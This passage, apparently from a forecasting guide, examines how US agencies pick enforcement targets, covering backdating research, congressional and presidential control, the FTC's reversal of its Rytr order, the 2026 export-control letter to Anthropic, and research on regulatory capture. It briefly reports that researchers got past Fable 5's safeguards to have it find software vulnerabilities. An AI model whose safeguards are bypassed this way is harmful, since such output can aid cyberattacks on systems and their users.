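An agency that uses the press for information would probably investigate the companies with the strongest signs of wrongdoing, famous or not. An agency responding to pressure would probably favor famous companies, keep investigating after the good leads run out, and react even to bad publicity that contains no lead. Researchers can use stock option backdating to test which pattern an agency's choice of companies fits, because improbably lucky grant dates show up in public data whether or not anyone investigates.

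Some of the evidence favors the SEC, which did not simply investigate the companies that newspapers had named. *Do the merits matter?* (Curtis and Myers 2016) used share prices to estimate how likely each company was to have backdated its option grants. The companies that the SEC investigated had more suspicious grants than those that newspapers had merely named.

Other studies are less flattering. Anginer and colleagues flagged 490 companies as likely backdaters between 2002 and 2005. They also identified 102 companies that the SEC or the Justice Department had investigated or prosecuted, only 48 of which were among the 490. The typical investigated company had a market value of about $1.8 billion, more than eight times the $213 million of the typical likely backdater.

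The small overlap makes the government's choices look worse than they were. The test covers only grants after 2001, although much backdating was older. It's also crude, because companies typically had three grant dates and a single lucky one was enough to flag a company. The gap in size is harder to dismiss. Focusing on large companies may have been sensible, since backdating there costs investors more, but it also fits an agency that wants to be seen acting. Li, Elayan and colleagues (2012) judged that 48 percent of the investigated companies had backdated unintentionally, which also suggests that the SEC investigated broadly.

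The clearest evidence that naming a company matters comes from private lawsuits. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (Donelson, Kartapanis and Yust 2021) compared companies that the *Journal* had named with others that were just as likely to have backdated. Shareholders sued 88 percent of the named companies and 4 percent of the others (Tippie College of Business 2021). The paper concluded that what the articles revealed, rather than the publicity itself, led to the suits. Shareholders' lawyers have no subpoena power before they sue, so they probably depend on the news more than the SEC does. The comparison can't show whether being named also attracts the SEC, because the researchers matched the two groups on government investigations.

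### A scandal that contained no leads

A cleaner test of pressure would be a scandal that embarrassed an agency without revealing any violation for it to pursue. One happened in April 2010, when the SEC's inspector general revealed that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography on government computers. Members of Congress said the staff should have been preventing the financial crisis.

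In *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, James Blann and Roger White compared the six regional offices where offenders worked with the five others from 2008 to 2013. Because they compared offices in the same quarter, SEC-wide changes such as new laws or budgets could not explain a difference. In the quarter when the scandal broke, the implicated offices opened about 145 percent more investigations of public companies, or about five per office instead of the usual two. The same happened a year later, when the SEC had to name the offices, and each surge lasted about one quarter.

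Serious accounting cases from those offices also rose. These cases usually follow years of investigation, so the offices had probably sped up cases already under way. The public could not see which offices had opened more investigations, but SEC leaders could, and Congress could press those leaders. So the news seems to have led SEC leaders, perhaps pressed by Congress, to put pressure on the offices. Eleven offices are a small sample, but new leads can't easily explain why only the implicated ones reacted.

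These studies suggest that publicity is the main influence on how much staff time the SEC gives a subject, while the strength of the evidence still affects which companies it picks within that subject. Almost all of this research concerns the SEC. The FTC receives complaints directly from consumers, so it may learn less from news coverage but feel just as much pressure from it.

### The issue-attention cycle

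The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about the environment, that public interest in many issues rises and falls in five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. Backdating fits these stages fairly well.

| Stage | What happens, according to Downs | Backdating |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Experts worry, but the public does not | Until 2005, when Lie's paper appeared |
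| Alarmed discovery | The public takes alarm and expects a quick solution | March to September 2006: front-page stories, first charges, a Senate hearing |
| Realizing the cost | People see how much a solution would cost, and whom | 2007: investigators have more than 160 companies to examine |
| Gradual decline | Interest fades and another issue takes over | 2008: the financial crisis, then Madoff |
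| Post-problem | Attention is low, but new rules and programs remain | From 2009: the last cases end, and disclosure rules from December 2006 stay |

Downs's explanation of the decline fits less well. He thought interest fades when people realize that solving a problem would require sacrifices from them. Ending backdating required none from the public, and the 2002 reporting rule had already reduced the practice. Interest more likely shifted because something worse happened. Akin Gump describes an SEC that had by then turned to the financial markets and Ponzi schemes.

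The cycle has two larger faults for forecasting. Downs gave no durations for the stages, so a forecaster can fit them to almost any issue afterward but can't easily use them to predict dates. The cycle also describes public attention, and cases come later. The UnitedHealth settlement came 21 months after the front-page article. Someone counting cases in 2007 and 2008 would have thought the subject was still getting a lot of attention, although the SEC had decided to pursue many of them in 2006.

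### What to expect with a new technology

Press exposure of misconduct involving a new technology should increase the number of investigations more than it speeds up the first case. Charges within about six months of a big exposé are plausible if investigators are already investigating one of the companies. Otherwise, the usual one to two years is the better guess.

The number of investigations can roughly double in half a year, as it did for backdating. Other companies in the same industry will probably get attention too, since SEC enforcement comes in waves within particular industries, according to research described in Loyola University Chicago's *Finding patterns*. Few violators will face charges, however. If investigators look at 10 percent of likely violators, as in the data from Anginer and colleagues, and charge 17 percent of those, a typical violator has a less than 2 percent chance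 of being charged. The chance should be several times higher for a large, well-known company.

Cases should get weaker as the wave goes on. If about one in five SEC inquiries normally leads to charges, a forecaster might use one in seven for an inquiry that opens a year after coverage has peaked. The studies support lowering the estimate, but the size of the reduction is a guess. A bigger scandal elsewhere should lower the chance of charges further, because the same staff would have to deal with it.

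Backdating was also unusually easy for outsiders to expose. Lie needed only share prices and public filings to show that something was wrong, and reporters could use the same data to name companies. Misuse of a new technology seldom leaves such clear evidence in public records, so most exposés of it will probably lead to fewer investigations than the backdating exposé did.

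## What Congress and the White House do to priorities

Bad publicity affects an agency partly through the politicians who can punish the agency. Congress writes its budget and calls its leaders to hearings, and the president chooses those leaders. For decades most research on this subject focused on Congress, because the law protected the heads of the FTC and similar agencies from being fired by the president. The Supreme Court removed that protection in June 2026. Congress still matters, but a forecaster predicting what an agency will do about AI should now look first at the White House.

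### Control without constant supervision

In the late 1970s, many observers thought that regulators were no longer under Congress's control. Members seldom held hearings on an agency's daily work, often knew few of its details, and paid little attention to appointments.

Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested this view against its opposite, that Congress controls what agencies do. The argument for congressional control, which they had explained for general readers a year earlier in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, rests on four premises. Appropriations subcommittees give more money to agencies that serve their members' constituents. Oversight committees influence appointments while candidates are being chosen, so little remains to settle at the confirmation hearing. Committee staff keep in regular, informal touch with agencies. Committees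 save public hearings and investigations for punishing agencies that don't do what the committees want.

If all four premises hold, an agency that fears punishment will rarely do anything to provoke it, so hearings will be rare. But hearings would also be rare if Congress weren't paying attention, so counting them can't show which explanation is right.

The argument depends on a busy committee finding out when an agency has gone astray. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained how this could happen in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look through a sample of an agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency themselves, such as access to its records and the right to challenge its decisions, and responds when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz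 thought legislators would prefer fire alarms, which use less of their time and let them take credit for fixing a voter's problem.

A company under investigation knows about it and can call its senator right away, but people hurt by a misleading AI product may not know that an agency could have acted. Complaints to Congress are therefore more likely to slow an enforcement case than to start one.

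### The FTC and its Senate subcommittee

Weingast and Moran used ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores members of Congress on their votes, to measure what the FTC's overseers wanted. The ratings alone predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. They then compared the ratings of the Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs with the mix of cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976.

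When the subcommittee's members were more liberal, the FTC devoted a larger share of its cases to the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer credit law that activists favored. It devoted a smaller share to older work, such as fur and wool labeling and the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. It covers only thirteen years, and the Truth in Lending Act's share of the caseload had to start at zero because the Act did not take effect until 1969. Anything else that grew over those years, such as public interest in consumer protection, would probably also correlate with that share.

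*An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987), by the political scientist Terry Moe, argued that the theory explained why legislators would want control much better than how they got it. An agency knows more about its work than its overseers do, and it has its own goals. Congress also shares its influence with the president and the courts, so an analysis that leaves them out may credit Congress with their effects. The FTC's history partly supports this objection. President Nixon appointed new leaders in 1970, after reports by Ralph Nader's researchers and the American Bar Association criticized the agency, and much of its activism followed under chairmen Nixon had chosen.

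### Television advertising to children

The best test of the theory is a fight the FTC lost. In April 1978 it proposed to restrict television advertising to children. The options included a ban on all advertising to children too young to understand its purpose, and a ban on advertising the sugary foods worst for teeth to somewhat older children. Critics called the FTC a "national nanny".

Congress retaliated with Senate hearings in September 1979, and one senator described the planned sanctions as "shock therapy for bureaucrats". In May 1980 Congress passed a law that barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for the advertising rule. The same law let Congress veto the agency's rules. The agency closed briefly that spring when its funding lapsed, and it dropped the proposal in 1981. AIER, a free-market research institute, compares the powers Congress used against the FTC to nuclear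 weapons, whose existence is normally enough to deter.

Weingast and Moran thought Congress had changed and the FTC had not kept up, though many people at the time saw a runaway agency that Congress had finally caught. Activist senators had encouraged much of the work that later drew criticism, and as late as 1977 members were scolding the FTC for moving too slowly. But only two of the subcommittee's fourteen members from 1976 remained in 1977, when it shrank to six. Its average ADA rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. Michael Pertschuk, who had been the Senate Commerce Committee's chief of staff and had written many of the consumer laws, became FTC chairman in early 1977, just as the senators who had supported those laws were leaving.

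This account explains why Congress turned against the FTC, but it fits the theory only partly. A commission highly sensitive to its subcommittee should have become more cautious in 1977. Instead, it proposed the children's rule more than a year after the subcommittee's membership changed. Weingast and Moran answered that an agency cannot quickly abandon work already under way, and they conceded that Pertschuk may have been stubborn or short-sighted. But the FTC had not formally proposed the rule when the membership changed, so Pertschuk's own views probably mattered more than the theory allows.

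Congress won, but more than two years passed between the turnover and the hearings, and stopping the rule took even longer. A forecaster should therefore expect a change in a committee's membership to affect an agency slowly when the agency's leaders disagree with the committee, and expect Congress to be better at stopping programs than starting them.

### Elections and the choice of targets

Politicians may also influence which companies an agency charges, and they may have an electoral reason to do so. In *Politician careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct*, Mihir Mehta and Wanli Zhao (2020) found that politicians were 31 percent more likely to lose a re-election campaign after the SEC had brought a financial misconduct case against a local company. If the normal chance of losing were 10 percent, it would rise to about 13 percent.

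Mehta and Zhao found that the SEC was less likely to charge companies in the districts of politicians with influence over the agency than companies elsewhere, and that it imposed smaller penalties when it did. The SEC also appeared to time its announcements opportunistically around those politicians' elections.

The comparison between districts can't prove that politicians intervened. Members of Congress with many financial companies in their district have good reason to seek a seat on the committee that oversees the SEC, so those districts may differ from others even without intervention. The timing is harder to explain this way, because the election calendar is fixed years in advance.

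Elections can also increase enforcement. Cohen and Li (2023), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, studied the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, using the fact that states elect senators in different years. Before a Senate election, the chance of a bribery case against a foreign company located in the senator's state rose by more than 200 percent. Equally international American companies in the same state saw no comparable increase. The effect was larger where the foreign companies were bigger competitors of local ones.

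Together the two papers suggest that politicians protect local companies and gain from cases against those companies' foreign rivals. If the same holds for AI, a Chinese developer is a more likely target before an election than an American one. But a small chance of a case would still be small if it tripled, for example from 0.5 percent to 1.5 percent.

### Letters and budgets

Members of Congress often write to agencies to demand action. The letters make news but seem to have little effect if the White House wants something else. In October 2025, four committee chairmen from the president's own party wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, about risky sectors such as chipmaking equipment. At a House hearing in July 2026 with Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, a Republican member was still asking why it had not acted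 (S&P Global, 2026).

Budgets are also an unreliable signal of enforcement, because more money lets an agency do more without making its leaders want to. BIS wanted to raise its enforcement funding by 147 percent, from $122 million to $301 million, although it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest gap since 2008.

### The president's power over commissioners

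Congress designed the FTC to keep some distance from the president. Kovacic and Winerman (2015) call the agency's relationship to the political process a vital consideration in its creation. No more than three of the five commissioners may come from one party, and they serve staggered seven-year terms. The FTC Act allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit the Supreme Court upheld in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

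President Trump set out to end this independence with Executive Order 14215, signed on February 18, 2025. The order made independent agencies submit their significant regulations to the White House for review, gave the White House budget office a say in how they spend their money, and bound their staff to the legal views of the president and the attorney general. The last requirement affects enforcement most directly, because an agency can't easily build a case on a reading of the law that the White House rejects.

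In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Their dismissal letters said their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered the government to reinstate her. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* reports that the appeals court left the order in force, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case.

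On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners violate the separation of powers (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that some offices do not carry executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In a separate, narrow decision, the Court said that Trump had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official a chance to answer the accusations behind her dismissal, the National Constitution Center reports. The SEC has even less protection than the FTC had, because its statute never limited the president's power to remove commissioners; courts had only assumed that it did.

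The ruling confirmed a power that the president already had in practice. In December 2025 the FTC, which had no Democratic members at the time, carried out the president's AI policy by cancelling one of its own orders.

### Withdrawing the order against Rytr

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration.

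Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools, was the first to benefit. In September 2024 the FTC had charged it with deception and unfairness as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of actions against five companies. One of Rytr's tools wrote customer reviews from very little input, and some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of them. Hogan Lovells recounts that the FTC alleged the tool's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. Rytr settled, and the consent order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service that writes reviews.

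On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside. The commissioners now found that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes their objection to condemning a product "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The commissioners also found that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers, contrary to the Action Plan. This was the FTC's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy.

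The risk to other AI orders depends on which reason mattered more. If it was the legal one, most of them should be safe. Reed Smith notes that FTC staff described three of the five cases in the sweep as familiar business-opportunity frauds, which do not depend on an untested theory. If it was the policy one, any order against an AI company could be next.

Judging by the dates, the legal objection probably determined which order the FTC cancelled, and the White House plan probably determined when. Andrew Ferguson and his fellow Republican commissioner had dissented from the Rytr case in 2024 on much the same legal ground. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025 but left the order in place until after the White House published its plan. Frankfurt Kurnit (2025), a law firm's commentary, also says that Rytr may have been an easy target because the case relied on an ambitious theory. By its own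 count, the FTC reopened more old orders in 2025 than in any earlier year, and it warns that few precedents are safe.

The reversal came a year after the order became final and five months after the plan, much faster than the 19 months a first case typically takes after a practice spreads. This is partly because cancelling an order requires no new investigation. The company also did not oppose the reversal. FTC orders commonly last twenty years, but a forecaster should now treat a contested order as likely to last only until the other political party takes over.

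### The export-control letter to Anthropic

The government acted far faster against Anthropic in June 2026, under a law that hardly anyone had expected it to use. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers would let the government examine powerful models before release, but expressly did not create a licensing requirement. On June 9, Anthropic released two models built on the same system, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners.

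On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) identifies this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

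The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an anonymous White House official calling the controls "a last resort". Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too.

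The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so some observers suspected revenge. But on June 26 OpenAI also limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only motive.

#### A doubtful legal basis

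Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that this letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a weak basis for restricting Canadians. Commerce had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or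 source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, presumably because members thought it lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a related objection. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who prompts Fable sees only its answers, never its code or its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The government could reply that rivals can train copies on those answers. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as that kind of export.

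A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The court had little time to rule, because Commerce began to relax the controls on June 26 by letting selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In return for Commerce lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to a letter described by DW. It also promised early access to future models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) suggests that the company's preparations to sell shares to the public gave it another reason to reach an agreement.

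#### Eighteen days

The government imposed the controls three days after the models' release and lifted them 18 days later. An SEC case takes about two years on average. Commerce could move this fast because it didn't have to prove that Anthropic had broken any law, and no commission had to vote. Kessler told the House hearing that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

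The letter did not charge Anthropic with a violation, so it was not an enforcement action. The episode would not have fulfilled a prediction that a federal agency would bring an enforcement action against a frontier developer by July 2026, even though the government had forced a leading company to withdraw its best products. OpenAI's case left even less of a formal record. The company held back GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and Axios reported on July 8 that they had approved a wide release.

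Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The group's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says that every developer now knows what may happen if it declines a "voluntary" request. Kessler partly supported this view when he told the House hearing that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if companies don't follow the voluntary route. The government still had not published the framework by October, and outsiders don't know, among other things, which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

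### Forecasting under presidential direction

The two cases suggest opposite conclusions. Presidential control made the Rytr reversal easier to forecast. Ferguson had published his objections, the president had made him chairman, and the White House had announced a review of old orders. Anyone following these events could have put the chance of a reversal above 50 percent by August 2025. A bipartisan commission whose members were protected from removal would have been harder to predict.

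The Anthropic letter was much harder to foresee. On June 8, four days before it arrived, an article on Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Commerce then cited a statute, though it was a weak fit, and got what it wanted before any court ruled. Earlier policy had also given little sign of such a move. In 2025 the administration scrapped the previous government's export rule for AI models as a burden on innovation. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the new approach to approvals "opaque" and "almost vibes-based".

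A forecaster can therefore predict the general direction of ordinary enforcement from the president's published policy, but should allow more uncertainty about sudden actions under unexpected laws. Legal analysis is a good way to predict whether an agency will win a long case, but it helps little in predicting whether officials will use a power that gets results within days.

Presidential control also links the agencies' decisions. Suppose a forecaster gives the SEC, the FTC and the Antitrust Division each a 20 percent chance of charging a certain AI company within two years. If the three decide independently, the chance that at least one will bring a case is about 49 percent. If all three follow the White House, it is 20 percent. The true figure is probably in between, and the *Slaughter* ruling moves it closer to 20 percent. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, so a forecaster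 should separately estimate the chance that they will bring a case.

The link also means that a change of president can change priorities at several agencies at once. The next president takes office in January 2029 and will be able to replace every FTC commissioner immediately. Because the SEC has five years to seek a penalty, its new leaders may choose to bring some cases in 2029 or 2030 that the current leadership declines, if the evidence still exists.

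## Industry influence and regulatory capture

Companies can influence an agency between elections by lobbying its officials, giving money to the politicians who oversee it, hiring its staff and supplying much of the information it works with. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses this influence to steer its regulator away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Forecasters should be slower than many people are to suspect capture when an agency fails to sue a rich company, because the other causes of inaction lead to different predictions.

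### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used that phrase. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples included occupational licensing, which keeps newcomers out of a trade. He told researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained and who lost. But almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so researchers who look for winners will nearly always find some.

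*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter test, in which capture occurs only when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns the law or its application away from the public interest and toward the industry's own interest. Under this test, anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favor, and show that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

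Few allegations of regulatory capture meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. Scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter proves only that Olney predicted this. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, comes closest to a proven case, but they find little proof even there that pressure from the airlines caused the board's policy.

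The "public interest" is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This definition works well for enforcement. For example, the securities laws forbid lying to investors, so an agency that repeatedly ignored AI companies' lies at the industry's urging would be moving away from the public interest, whatever anyone thinks of AI.

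Carpenter and Moss also separate capture that adds regulation from capture that removes it. Stigler worried about the first kind, in which established companies use rules to shut out competitors. The second kind, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, weakens rules and reduces the enforcement that costs companies money. It is the more obvious danger in the cases in this section. Carpenter and Moss think most capture is weak, meaning that the regulation is still better than none.

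They concede their standard may miss real cases of capture. A forecaster doesn't need to meet it, since a 30 percent suspicion of capture can still change an estimate. But the suspicion should rest on some evidence that connected companies fare better than others, not just on the absence of an enforcement case.

### Inaction with other causes

A staff shortage can look like regulatory capture. While the SEC worked through the stock option backdating scandal, it did less about other accounting problems. A company with one of those problems might have seemed protected when the SEC had only assigned its staff elsewhere.

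Dropping a weak case can look like regulatory capture, especially when the defendants are rich. The SEC, for example, dropped its suit against Broadcom's founders only after a judge had thrown out the related criminal cases.

Officials may also sincerely believe that a case was wrong. When the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, it helped a company in a favored industry, but Andrew Ferguson, by then the chairman, had published much the same legal objection to the case in 2024, when he was in the minority. Views that officials stated publicly before they had the power to act on them are good evidence against capture.

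Political direction is harder to distinguish from capture. The SEC dropped its crypto cases in 2025 after a presidential election had changed its leadership. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have endorsed is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation that an agency starts itself. But an industry can lobby a president as well as an agency, so White House direction doesn't rule out capture, and one must also ask whether the industry influenced the White House.

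Enforcement can fall because there are fewer companies to police, rather than because of regulatory capture. The three main federal bank regulators brought an average of 341 enforcement actions a year from 2017 to 2019 and 263 a year from 2023 to 2025, a drop of 23 percent, according to Banking Dive. The number of banks fell by about 30 percent between 2015 and 2025. Adjusted for the number of banks, enforcement rose at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, stayed about flat at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and fell steeply at the Federal Reserve, which makes the Federal Reserve the best of the three places to start looking for capture.

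Most of these explanations predict that regulators will treat companies that did similar things alike, but capture predicts that companies with connections will do better. Researchers have tested this prediction directly.

### Lobbying

*Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008) studied 205 large corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Frauds at companies that lobbied the federal government lasted 711 days on average before anyone detected them, compared with 594 days at companies that did not lobby. The gap was about 300 days among companies of similar size and market value in the same industry. Regulators were the first to detect 12 percent of the frauds at lobbying companies and 19 percent of the others. Companies spent 29 percent more on lobbying in years when they were committing fraud than in other years.

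This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The simple difference of 117 days could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Judging from the averages, only about 70 of the frauds involved companies that lobbied, so the gap in detection by regulators is about five cases. Regulators found only one in six of all the frauds, so pressure on them can't easily explain a delay of four months or more across the whole group. Yu and Yu suggest other ways lobbying could delay detection, such as by loosening accounting rules. The sample contains only detected frauds, so it can't show whether lobbying helped others escape detection.

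Research on banks avoids that last problem by including banks that never faced a case. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert 2019) found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied. If a bank that didn't lobby had a 2 percent chance of facing an action in a given year, a similar bank that lobbied would have about a 1.1 percent chance.

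Lambert found that banks that lobbied took more risk and performed worse than other banks. This fits capture better than the innocent explanation, that lobbyists give regulators useful information and a bank that explains itself well deserves fewer actions. That explanation would lead us to expect lobbying banks to be at least as sound as the rest. Information may still account for some of the lobbying, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Igan and Lambert (2019), in *Bank Lobbying*, reviewed the wider research on banks and judged it consistent with capture overall.

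Neither study shows what the companies intended, which is the part of the definition that people most often skip. *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, by the legal scholar Reilly Steel, comes closer to showing intent, using nearly two decades of SEC investigation records obtained through a freedom-of-information request. It found that when the SEC investigated politically active companies, they raised their lobbying spending by about 32 percent and shifted campaign money toward incumbents, party leaders and committee leaders. Because most investigations are secret, the companies were probably reacting to the investigation itself rather than to bad press. Steel did not test whether the extra spending worked.

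A jump in lobbying might be a sign of an undisclosed investigation. For AI companies, this sign is nearly useless at the moment, because their lobbying is rising anyway as Congress and the White House argue over AI policy.

### Political connections

Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, looked at long-term connections built through campaign contributions and lobbying. The study started with companies that had corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006. This is a sensible design because such corrections commonly trigger SEC cases, so the agency had a reason to look at all of them.

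In one study, politically connected companies were less likely to face an SEC case and paid lower penalties when they did. The benefit was larger when their money went to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC, or to lobbyists who had once worked there. This pattern is the most persuasive part of the study. If connected companies did better only because they were large and had good lawyers, it shouldn't matter so much which politician got the money. According to the International Business Times, companies that raised their contributions by $1 million over five years halved their chance of prosecution. Few companies give on that scale, so most connections should reduce the risk by much less.

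An equally careful study found evidence against capture. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews companies' annual reports and sends comment letters with questions that the companies must answer. In *Is the SEC captured?*, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) matched companies that made political contributions with similar companies that did not, using letters from 2005 to 2012. They found that 38.5 percent of the contributors received a letter, compared with 33.7 percent of the others. Companies that lobbied the SEC directly, or gave heavily to the legislators who oversee it, were also more likely to get one.

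The letters to connected companies raised more issues, took longer to resolve and involved more senior staff than letters to other companies. A captured agency would presumably have left the connected companies alone.

Heese and colleagues considered several ways to reconcile this with the research on enforcement. The division may help connected companies fix their problems early and avoid a case, but this would take more coordination inside the SEC than its officials describe. Companies prone to fraud may also underreport their political contributions, which would bias the earlier studies. The researchers favor a third explanation, that staff treat political connections as a warning sign and that correcting problems at the letter stage leaves less to enforce later.

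It is also possible that influence works only on enforcement. Commissioners, who are political appointees, vote on cases but not on comment letters. Heese and colleagues say this alone wouldn't explain why connected companies get more letters, though it could explain why they face fewer charges. Companies have much more reason to use their influence against a fraud case, which can force out the chief executive, than against a letter, which takes some time and causes some embarrassment. Correia's result probably still holds for enforcement, but the comment letters make it hard to believe that the whole agency serves connected companies.

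### The revolving door

Many SEC lawyers leave for law firms that defend companies against the SEC. While at the SEC, they might go easy on future employers, or they might be tough to show their skill. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested this by tracking the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. Wins and losses were a poor measure of toughness because 93 percent of the cases settled, so the researchers used the money collected, whether there was a parallel criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

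Lawyers who left for private firms had won larger sums than the others, but did not differ on the other two measures. The results were clearest for those who joined firms with a large SEC defense practice. A lawyer whose next firm was at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28 percent more money than one whose next firm was at the median, and was about 7 percentage points more likely to have charged the chief executive. The lawyers with the most to gain from pleasing future employers therefore seem to have been the toughest enforcers.

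Some outcomes were weaker, however, when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or moved to firms that already employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases the SEC filed, so it can't detect a lawyer who quietly lets a company go. An investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had criticized the revolving door, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could track every way the practice affects the SEC.

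Pay records suggest that some federal employees accept lower salaries to protect their chances of an outside job. Senior employees paid above a set threshold may not contact their former agency on business for a year after leaving. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined records of 22 million federal employees and found suspicious clusters just below that threshold at 35 agencies. At those agencies, 31 percent of the employees who had to choose between higher pay and staying below the threshold gave up about $11,000 a year to stay below it. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and the cluster appeared there only afterward, so the ban very probably caused it.

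Agencies with such clusters issued fewer and cheaper rules, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues read as a sign of capture. This inference is weaker than the first because agencies differ in many ways besides their employees' career plans. The researchers acknowledge that whatever leads people to cluster might also reduce the number of rules.

The two studies are compatible because a lawyer can build a reputation by winning a big case, while an official who drafts rules gains little by antagonizing an industry. The study of lawyers is more relevant to forecasting enforcement, and it gives no reason to expect small penalties once the SEC has sued. Whether the revolving door reduces the number of suits is still unknown.

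### Information from the industry

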